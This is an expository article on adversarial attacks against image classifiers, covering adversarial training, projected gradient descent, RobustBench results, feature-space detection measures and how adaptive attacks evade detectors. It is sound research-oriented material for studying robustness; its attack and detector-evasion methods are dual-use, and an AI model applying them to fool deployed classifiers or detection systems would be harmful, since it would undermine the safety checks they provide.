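# Adversarial examples in the feature space of adversarially trained classifiers, and why these classifiers still fail

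## How do adversarially trained classifiers work, and how often do they still fail?

Adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. At every step of training, an attack algorithm alters the training photographs so that the current version of the network gets them wrong, and the network learns from these altered photographs. Ordinary networks, which learn from unaltered photographs, fail on practically every attacked image, while the best adversarially trained networks get most of them right. But on CIFAR-10, the standard test set of small images, the best network still misclassifies about 26% of the test images when an attacker may shift each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

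Nearly all research on these remaining failures is about image classification under small, bounded changes of this kind. The results may not hold for other types of input or for attackers who are not held to these limits.

### From pixels to a class

A digital color image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog, airplane and truck, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier passes this list through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero.

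Most CIFAR-10 classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and colors, and channels in late layers to larger patterns, though no one assigns these roles and many channels have no obvious meaning.

Near the end, the network averages each channel over its grid, which leaves one number per channel. These numbers are features, and the full list of them is the feature vector, $h$. In WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network that appears throughout this literature, $h$ has 640 entries. A final layer turns $h$ into one score per class, the logits:

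$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where $w_k$ is a list of learned weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one. Training adjusts all the weights in the network, written together as $\theta$, to lower the cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

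### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a fixed budget, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how one measures size. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, but all of them may move at once. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. Under the $\ell_2$ norm the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, usually 0.5 for CIFAR-10. An attacker with that budget could change one pixel value by half its range, or spread a much fainter change over the whole image. (Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, so the two standard budgets are not equally generous.)

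*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$. Moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, so the same change per pixel has a larger effect on an image with more pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the sum increases by about 96 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

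This argument led to the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. Backpropagation, which computes how the loss depends on each weight during training, can also compute how it depends on each pixel. The attack uses this result to move every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

### Projected gradient descent

A deep network is not a weighted sum, so one large step based on the slope at the starting point can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slope each time:

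1. Start from the original image $x$ plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value of the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel value has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, set it back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection.
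5. Repeat from the second step, typically between ten and a hundred times.

In symbols, for the $\ell_\infty$ budget,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ is the projection back into it. With an $\ell_2$ budget the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation. A targeted version lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the right one.

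PGD climbs a loss surface with many peaks, so it could get stuck on a low one. To check this, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, in directions nearly at right angles to each other, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. They measured 46% accuracy under attack, and after years of better attacks, the public leaderboard's entry for their paper is 44.04%.

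### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem with another inside it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part, $\max_{\delta \in S}$, is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss for one image $x$ with label $y$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over images drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer part, $\min_\theta$, is training, which finds the weights $\theta$ that make the average as small as possible. A network that brought this average close to zero would have almost no adversarial examples within the budget, whatever the attack.

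In practice, training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of images, the training program runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training because of the extra attack steps.

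The label $y$ does not change inside the brackets, so the objective treats every image within the budget of a frog image as a frog. For a few attacked images, people disagree with that label. These are invalid adversarial images, and they make failures harder to count.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mix of clean digits and digits attacked with their one-step method. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on random noise of the same size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, which is good evidence that the improvement came from choosing worst-case perturbations. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, it was still confident, assigning its wrong answer an average probability of 81.4%.

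TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty for the largest shift in output probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss as $L_{CE}(y, f_\theta(x)) + \lambda \max_{\delta} KL(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta))$, where $KL$ measures the difference between two probability distributions and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

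### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so they run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might have fooled the network on some of those images.

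Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page reproduces a small example from the documentation of RobustBench, the field's main public leaderboard. The example tests one adversarially trained network against a progressively stronger attacker. The network classifies 46 of 50 clean test images correctly. Plain PGD reduces that to 29, or 58%. A stronger version of PGD reduces it to 27, and a second attack with a different loss function then causes one more error, leaving 26, or 52%.

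The gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack can be larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a low-compute training method, built on one-step attacks, that reaches 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, is the usual remedy. It counts a network as robust on an image only if the network withstands all four. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other pushes the image toward particular wrong classes using a loss based on differences between logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that moves the image into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring it closer to being misclassified.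 Because it doesn't use gradients, it can succeed where misleading gradients make the other three fail.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to more than 120 models under common limits on perturbation size. Some designs make gradients useless to an attacker without making the network any harder to fool, so RobustBench accepts only networks that have generally nonzero gradients with respect to the input, use no randomness, and run no optimization loop to reach an answer. Outside researchers can also submit attacks tailored to one model. The leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained for each model as its "best known robust accuracy."

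These tailored attacks matter most for defenses added to an already trained network. One CIFAR-10 entry attaches a neural-ODE block, a component that solves a differential equation, to an existing robust model. Its accuracy under AutoAttack alone is 71.28%, almost five points above the original model's 66.56%. When the evaluation also includes adversarial images made against the original model, its accuracy falls to 64.20%, about two points below the original.

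Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, and proofs can give a lower bound. One small network on the same list has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But that network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. For the large models at the top of the list, only attack results are available.

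### How things stand in late 2026

The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It correctly classifies 93.68% of clean test images and 73.71% of attacked ones. An ordinary network on the same list scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% on attacked ones.

Many papers give a higher record of 75.28%, measured with AutoAttack alone after adding MeanSparse, an operator that flattens small variations in feature values, to this same WideResNet-94-16. A tailored attack, which replaces the operator with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operator. The result is nearly the same on the CIFAR-100 list, which covers images of the same size in 100 classes. According to RobustBench, MeanSparse falls there from 44.78% to 42.25%, and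 the unmodified network leads with 42.66%.

On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into 1,000 classes, Wang and colleagues report the highest accuracy under attack. They trained a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with about a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web. It correctly classifies 71.0% of 5,000 validation images under AutoAttack. The best earlier model in their comparison reached 59.6%.

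| Test set | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 12.9% |

The last column is the difference between the previous two. Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure even if the network already misclassifies the clean version. The best model misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, but this includes the roughly 6% of all images that it gets wrong without an attack. The attack itself accounts for about one image in five. The ImageNet row looks better partly because its customary perturbation budget is half as large.

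Better networks than these may exist, since no entry on the CIFAR-10 list is newer than 2024. It is hard to tell from the list alone whether progress has slowed or people have stopped submitting. Researchers still rely on RobustBench. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) took 17 of its ImageNet classifiers from there.

### The cost in clean accuracy

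*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy on unaltered inputs is lost through adversarial training. It calculates the difference in this accuracy between a "vanilla" network, trained without attacks, and each of the 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench catalogued in four settings. The difference depends heavily on the choice of vanilla network.

The average robust model trails the best recorded vanilla model by 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 29.5 on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet. These gaps reflect differences in design and, in some cases, data, as well as the effect of adversarial training. They shrink to 7.6, 17.5 and 8.5 points when the comparison is with vanilla networks of the same or a similar architecture. This second set seems the better estimate of the effect of adversarial training itself, although Bunzel could find an exact architectural match for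 only 90 of the 186 models and used a related design for most of the others.

The most robust models lose less accuracy on unaltered images than the average adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust trail the best ordinarily trained model, which reaches 99.5%, by 5.9 points. The top-ranked model is only 1.1 points behind the ordinarily trained model that RobustBench lists, but this gap understates the loss from adversarial training, because the robust model is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models are still 21.2 points behind the best ordinarily trained one.

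### Two questions about the failures

One can treat an attacked image as a security failure or as an adversarial counterfactual, an example of a small change that makes the model name another class. The term applies whether or not a person can see the change. If PGD changes the prediction from "frog" to "deer" by altering a texture, the alteration is evidence about what the network uses to tell frogs from deer, and the feature vector shows how the alteration affected the output.

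For the network to classify a frog image as a deer, the perturbation must change the features by some $\Delta h$ for which $(w_{deer} - w_{frog}) \cdot \Delta h$ exceeds the frog logit's original lead. Many different changes can do this. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is 6.4, there are 640 features, and the two classes' weights differ by 0.1 on each. A single feature could close the gap by moving 64 units, probably far beyond anything a natural image produces. Alternatively, all 640 features could move by 0.1 each, and none would look unusual on its own. Both changes have the same effect on the gap between the logits, so telling them apart requires measuring the features themselves. The difference matters for defense, because clipping extreme feature values could stop the first attack but would not affect the second.

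A complete description of an attacked image's features would not establish why the network misclassifies it. The feature vector of an attacked frog image might lie among those of real deer images. Its features would then not be unusual, and the error would come from the earlier layers that produced them, from the training that shaped those layers, or possibly from the label, if the picture now really does look like a deer. If the feature values were unusual, they might cause the error, or they might be a side effect of an attack that would have succeeded without them.

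## How is an unusual feature vector measured?

A feature vector can be unusual in at least three ways. It can be very long, meaning its features are large overall. A single feature can lie far outside its range on natural images. Or every feature can have an ordinary value, but in a combination that natural images almost never produce. People call all three "extreme," but a vector can be extreme in one way and ordinary in the others, so a claim that attacks produce extreme features is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

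Every measure also needs a reference group. If a network classifies an attacked image of a frog as a deer, the reference group could be all training images, only the frogs, or only the deer. Detectors usually use the predicted class or the closest class, because the true class is unknown at test time.

### Length and single features

The simplest measure is the feature norm, the length of the vector:

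$$\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}$$

The norm of $h$ is different from $\|\Delta h\|_2$, the length of the change that an attack causes. An attack that raises some features and lowers others can move $h$ a long way without changing its norm. Measuring $\Delta h$ also requires the original image, which is available to a researcher but not to a detector.

The z-score looks at one feature, or channel, at a time:

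$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ over natural images. A feature with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution has a z-score beyond 3 in either direction on about 0.27% of images. With 640 such features, an average natural image would have one or two such scores by chance, so a single score of 3 does not indicate an attack. Real features are often far from Gaussian. A channel that stays near zero on most images and responds strongly to a few will have z-scores of 5 or 6 on normal photographs. For such channels, it is safer to measure the share of natural images that produce a larger value.

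### Combinations of features

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. For the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of class $c$, it is

$$D_c(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (h-\mu_c)}$$

where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. In effect, the formula divides the displacement in every direction by the spread of natural images in that direction.

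Suppose there are only two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, -1.5)$ have the same norm, 2.12, and all their z-scores are 1.5 in size. For $(1.5, -1.5)$ the squared distance is

$$D^2 = \frac{1.5^2 + 1.5^2 + 2(0.9)(1.5)(1.5)}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{8.55}{0.19} = 45$$

so $D$ is about 6.7. For $(1.5, 1.5)$ the last term in the numerator changes sign, which gives $D^2 = 0.45/0.19 \approx 2.4$ and a distance of about 1.5. The two features nearly always rise and fall together, so a point where one is high and the other low is very rare. If the features are Gaussian, about 31% of natural images lie farther out than $(1.5, 1.5)$, but only about two in ten billion lie farther out than $(1.5, -1.5)$.

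These numbers do not apply to a real feature vector, because typical distances grow with the number of features. For 640 Gaussian features, the average squared distance is 640, so a typical natural image lies about 25 from its class mean, and a distance of 6.7 would be remarkably small.

Directions in which the training images hardly vary can also make distances misleading, because dividing by a tiny spread turns a tiny displacement into a huge distance. An earlier detector worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because attacked images stood out along the directions of least variation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) traced this to the blank border around each digit, where pixels are almost always exactly zero and attacks typically make them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, they found no detectable difference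 between attacked and unmodified images.

A large Mahalanobis distance may also be unrelated to the error. The network's prediction depends only on differences between logits, and with ten classes these depend on at most nine directions in feature space. An attack could move a 640-entry feature vector far along the other 631 directions without changing the prediction.

### Neighbors of a feature vector

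Some measures avoid the assumption that features are Gaussian and look at nearby training images instead. Kernel density gives a high score to a vector with many close neighbors:

$$\hat{K}(h) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h - h_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$X_t$ is the set of training images in the predicted class $t$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close a neighbor must be to count. If $\sigma$ is too small, even natural images seem isolated, but if it is too large, the estimate smooths over the gaps that an attacked image might fall into.

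Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly neighbors accumulate with distance. In a space of $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^m$. So if 10 training images lie within some distance of $h$ and 40 lie within twice that distance, the local dimension is about 2. If 320 lie within twice the distance, it is about 5. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbors:

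$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(h) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

When most neighbors are nearly as far away as the farthest one, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the estimate is high. Ma and colleagues expected this for attacked images. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space, but an attack can change every pixel, so it will probably leave that region and end up with neighbors from several different parts of the data. In one of their illustrations, an attacked and a normal point have the same number of neighbors (50), the same mean neighbor distance (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). Their LID estimates are 4.36 and 1.53. (LID describes the surroundings of one point, which is a different matter from the dimension of a whole class region.)

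### Detection studies, 2017 to 2019

Researchers first used these measures to build detectors, programs that flag attacked images. The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Random guessing scores 50%. The four best-known studies tested their detectors on ordinary networks.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, computed kernel density in the last hidden layer. They followed a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack and saw the density under the true class fall while the density under the wrong class rose. The two densities usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. On CIFAR-10, with a 12-layer convolutional network, a one-step attack lowered an image's density in 70% of cases, and an iterative attack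 that continued well past the first misclassification lowered it in 99%. Their final detector combined density with a measure of how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. Its AUROC was 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% on MNIST.

Ma and colleagues estimated LID at every layer of a similar network, comparing each image with a batch of only 100 normal images. A simple classifier then combined the estimates. It reached 82.4% on CIFAR-10 against the one-step attack and 98.9% against the strongest attack they tried. Kernel density alone reached 64.9% and 91.4%. The LID estimates were useful only in the late, fully connected layers and separated attacked from normal images best at the output.

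The Mahalanobis distance did better still in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). Lee and colleagues chose it because, if the features of each class are Gaussian and all classes share one covariance matrix, Bayes' rule gives exactly the softmax formula, with weights $w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. This does not prove that a trained network's features are Gaussian, since softmax classifiers can work with features of other shapes. But they found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the network's own output layer.

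Their detector measures the distance at several depths of the network and learns a weight for each. The table shows its AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet, a standard convolutional network. The iterative attack is closely related to PGD. DeepFool looks for the shortest path across a class boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack uses optimization to find a small change that causes a misclassification.

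| Measure | One-step attack | Iterative attack | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density plus network confidence | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| LID | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |

Each detector behind these figures had been tuned on examples of the attack it was tested on. When Lee and colleagues tuned the detectors on the one-step attack alone, the Mahalanobis detector still reached 93.9% against Carlini–Wagner. The kernel density detector fell to 16.2% against the iterative attack, far worse than guessing, because it now scored natural images as more suspicious than attacked ones. So attacked images do not all deviate in the same direction, and by some measures a strong attack makes an image look more typical than a natural one.

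The high AUROC figures also do not show that the final feature vector is unusual, because Lee and colleagues often got better separation from earlier layers than from the final features, including for DeepFool. Ma and colleagues had found the reverse with LID, so the layer where the deviation appears seems to depend on the measure and the network.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured how the feature vector moves when someone adds random noise to the image. For predicted class $y$ and another class $z$, their statistic is the change in the gap between the two logits:

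$$g_{y,z} = (w_z - w_y) \cdot \big(h(x+\eta) - h(x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the noise. They average this over many noise samples and convert it to a z-score using the changes seen on natural images. On an attacked frog, noise tends to push the features back toward "frog," because the attack has found a narrow region with the original class on most sides. Against PGD at 8/255 on a WideResNet, the test detected 99.1% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones.

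Roth and colleagues also measured $\Delta h$ directly. PGD moved the features much farther than random noise of about the same size did, and much more of the movement was along the direction that separates the two classes' weights. The attacked images were also farther from the nearest class boundary than natural images were, with a mean distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. This is good evidence that PGD causes unusually large feature changes in ordinary networks, but it doesn't show whether the resulting feature vectors are themselves unusual.

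### Why good detection scores can mislead

Most of these scores come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows the measure can use it to search for an image that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts.

Carlini and Wagner did this for ten detectors, including both of Feinman and colleagues' measures, and evaded all of them. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed even against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them. On MNIST, evading the kernel density detector raised the average $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images remained indistinguishable from the originals.

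No special attack was needed to defeat kernel density on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with the closest adversarial example they could find, and 80% of the time the adversarial example had the higher density. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92% of images, but they used a different network and a different version of the same attack. Their version changes few pixels by large amounts, and its perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ size of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner minimized the $\ell_2$ size itself and needed only about 0.17 on an undefended network. The results most likely differ because large perturbations leave traces in the features that small ones don't.

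Designers of detectors now often attack their own work, but a failed attack is weak evidence of security. Ma and colleagues added LID to an attack's objective, and the attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images even when the detector used a single layer. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the random switch-off measure also left 60% of the attacked images detected. They then changed the objective and, by Roth and colleagues' account, fooled that detector on CIFAR-10 98% of the time. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found that LID was also ineffective against a simpler attack, in which the attacker makes the adversarial examples on a different network.

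Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who optimized against the noise. Detection on the WideResNet fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms, and accuracy after their correction step was 56.0%. An adversarially trained version of the network, tested without the detector as a comparison, had 55.2% accuracy under ordinary PGD. This rough comparison suggests that the detector helped about as much as adversarial training once the attacker knew about it. It probably helped less, since *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that other researchers later exposed flaws in the test using PGD with a custom objective.

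Each of these evasions is an image that a network misclassifies even though its features look typical by the detector's measure. An attack on an ordinary network can therefore succeed without producing the kinds of unusual features these detectors look for.

### From detection to classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection and classification are equivalent tasks if one ignores computing time and allows for a factor of two in the perturbation budget. This holds even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

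In the proof, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such detector one can build a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly attacked image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

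1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search must succeed, because $x$ is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The detector is robust over that distance and has accepted the image, so the image's label must be correct. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, in that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

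The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, one can build a detector for distance $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified image within $\varepsilon/2$. This version costs clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects natural images that the classifier could be made to misclassify. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, would become a detector with 73.71% at 16/255, but its accuracy on clean images would fall from 93.68% to the same 73.71%. (This takes the leaderboard figure as the true robust accuracy.)

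Both constructions require searching every image in a 3,072-dimensional ball, which no one can do efficiently for a deep network. The theorem therefore doesn't produce a usable classifier, and fast robust detectors might still exist even if fast robust classifiers don't. Tramèr's skepticism is partly empirical, because the construction needs no additional training data, only more computation when the classifier runs, and he knew of no way to turn extra computation into robustness. On this view, an unusually good detector should be as surprising as the classifier it implies.

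He applied this test to 14 published detectors. When a detector's error rates were reported separately, he added the false-alarm rate, the rate of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate, then subtracted the total from 100% to get the robust accuracy. Against the informed attacker, for example, Roth and colleagues' seven-layer network had a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, missed 24.5% of attacks and had an ordinary error rate of 6.2%, which leaves about 66%. The table compares three of the CIFAR-10 claims with the best classifier Tramèr had for half the perturbation budget.

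| Detector | Budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | $\ell_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any then known, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Roth and colleagues' claim was one of the two that did not imply a better classifier, but attackers still found flaws in their detector, so a claim can be wrong even without that implication.

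Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

### Tests on adversarially trained networks

Researchers still use the older measures. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its method with LID and with Lee and colleagues' detector, on ResNet and DenseNet classifiers. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) measures the intrinsic dimensionality of a model's gradients instead of its features. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC of 97.2% against AutoAttack, on a ResNet-18 with no planted backdoor. Tests on adversarially trained networks are much rarer.

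*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) runs one such test on images that change by at least a set amount while the network's prediction stays the same, which is nearly the opposite of the usual attack. A Mahalanobis detector flagged these images perfectly when the attacker did not try to evade it. An attacker who also moved the images' features toward those of natural images evaded it completely, without weakening the attack. The same method worked against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 45% robust accuracy under PGD. It also worked against a detector fitted to separate data, so the attacker only had to know the type of detector.

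*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) is closer to the standard setting. Its detector checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The paper tests it with three adversarially trained classifiers, under an attack that takes the detector into account. With the most robust of the three, the share of attacked images that were either classified correctly or flagged rose from 55.88% to 83.08%. If the budget were the usual 8/255, Tramèr's reduction would turn this result into a classifier with at most 83% robust accuracy at 4/255. That is not far above the 79% in his table, so the claim would be much less surprising than most of the 14 he examined.

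In the same results, the detector flagged 73% of attacked images for the most robust classifier. That classifier got 44.1% of images wrong and detection gained 27.2 points, so the detector caught only about 62% of the failures. For the two less robust classifiers, it flagged failures slightly more often than attacked images in general. Three classifiers are too few to establish a trend, but the numbers are what one would expect if the attacks that still succeed against a more robust model produce less unusual feature vectors.

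## Do attacks on adversarially trained models produce extreme feature values?

Attacks on adversarially trained models probably don't usually produce extreme feature values, but the evidence is indirect. In ordinary networks, attacked images produce larger feature values on average than natural images do, and adversarial training removes most of that difference. The main difference that remains is extra activity in many channels that lower the correct class's score. But nearly all the published measurements are averages over many images, which can look ordinary even if some images have extreme values. None of the studies discussed here measures how often an attack on an adversarially trained network pushes a feature outside the range that natural images produce.

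### Average feature values

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG16. They averaged each entry of the 512-channel feature vector just before the output, once over the natural test images and once over the same images after a 20-step PGD attack.

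In the ordinary networks, the averages were generally higher on attacked images than on clean ones. In the adversarially trained networks, the averages for clean and attacked images were much closer, because attacked images produced smaller values than in the ordinary networks. Bai and colleagues' explanation, which they draw from earlier work and did not test themselves, is that adversarial training limits how much the later layers amplify small changes in their input.

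An attack might give a frog image the features of a natural deer image. If attacks only swapped classes like this, and roughly as many images moved into each class as out of it, these averages would hardly change, because they cover all the classes together. The higher averages in ordinary networks therefore suggest that attacks there do more than swap classes. The small difference in adversarially trained networks could mean that attacks only swap classes, or that most attacks barely move the features.

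An attack can fool a network on most images even after adversarial training has made its features harder to change. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) measured the average squared change that attacks caused in each normalized feature of small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The changes were smaller after adversarial training than after ordinary training. But the adversarial training used only a one-step attack, and PGD still reduced accuracy to 6.1% on MNIST and 10.4% on CIFAR-10.

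### How many channels become active

Bai and colleagues also counted how often each channel of ResNet-18 was active on images of a single class. They called a channel active if its value exceeded 1% of the largest channel value. In the ordinary network, attacked images often activated channels that natural images of the class rarely activate, and they activated the class's most frequently active channels less often than natural images did. This spread activity more evenly across the 512 channels.

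Adversarial training seems to have reduced both the high feature values and this even spread, though it reduced the spread less completely. In the adversarially trained network that Bai and colleagues tested, natural and attacked images activated the channels at similar rates, except that attacked images still activated some of the channels that natural images use least, roughly those ranked 350 to 500. In their abstract, Bai and colleagues make a stronger claim, that adversarial training fixes the high feature values but not the even spread.

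This count can't detect extreme values because the threshold is so low. A channel at 2% of the largest value counts as active, just like the largest channel. An attack could activate a hundred extra channels without making any of them large.

Adversarially trained networks also show more widespread activity on unaltered images. In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) examined the channels at the output of each block of layers and counted those that were densely active on every image in the dataset, meaning that at least 95% of the positions in the channel's grid exceeded a threshold. Adversarially trained networks had more of these channels in every architecture and dataset they tried, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and several larger networks on ImageNet. In most cases, the number also grew with the perturbation budget used in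 training.

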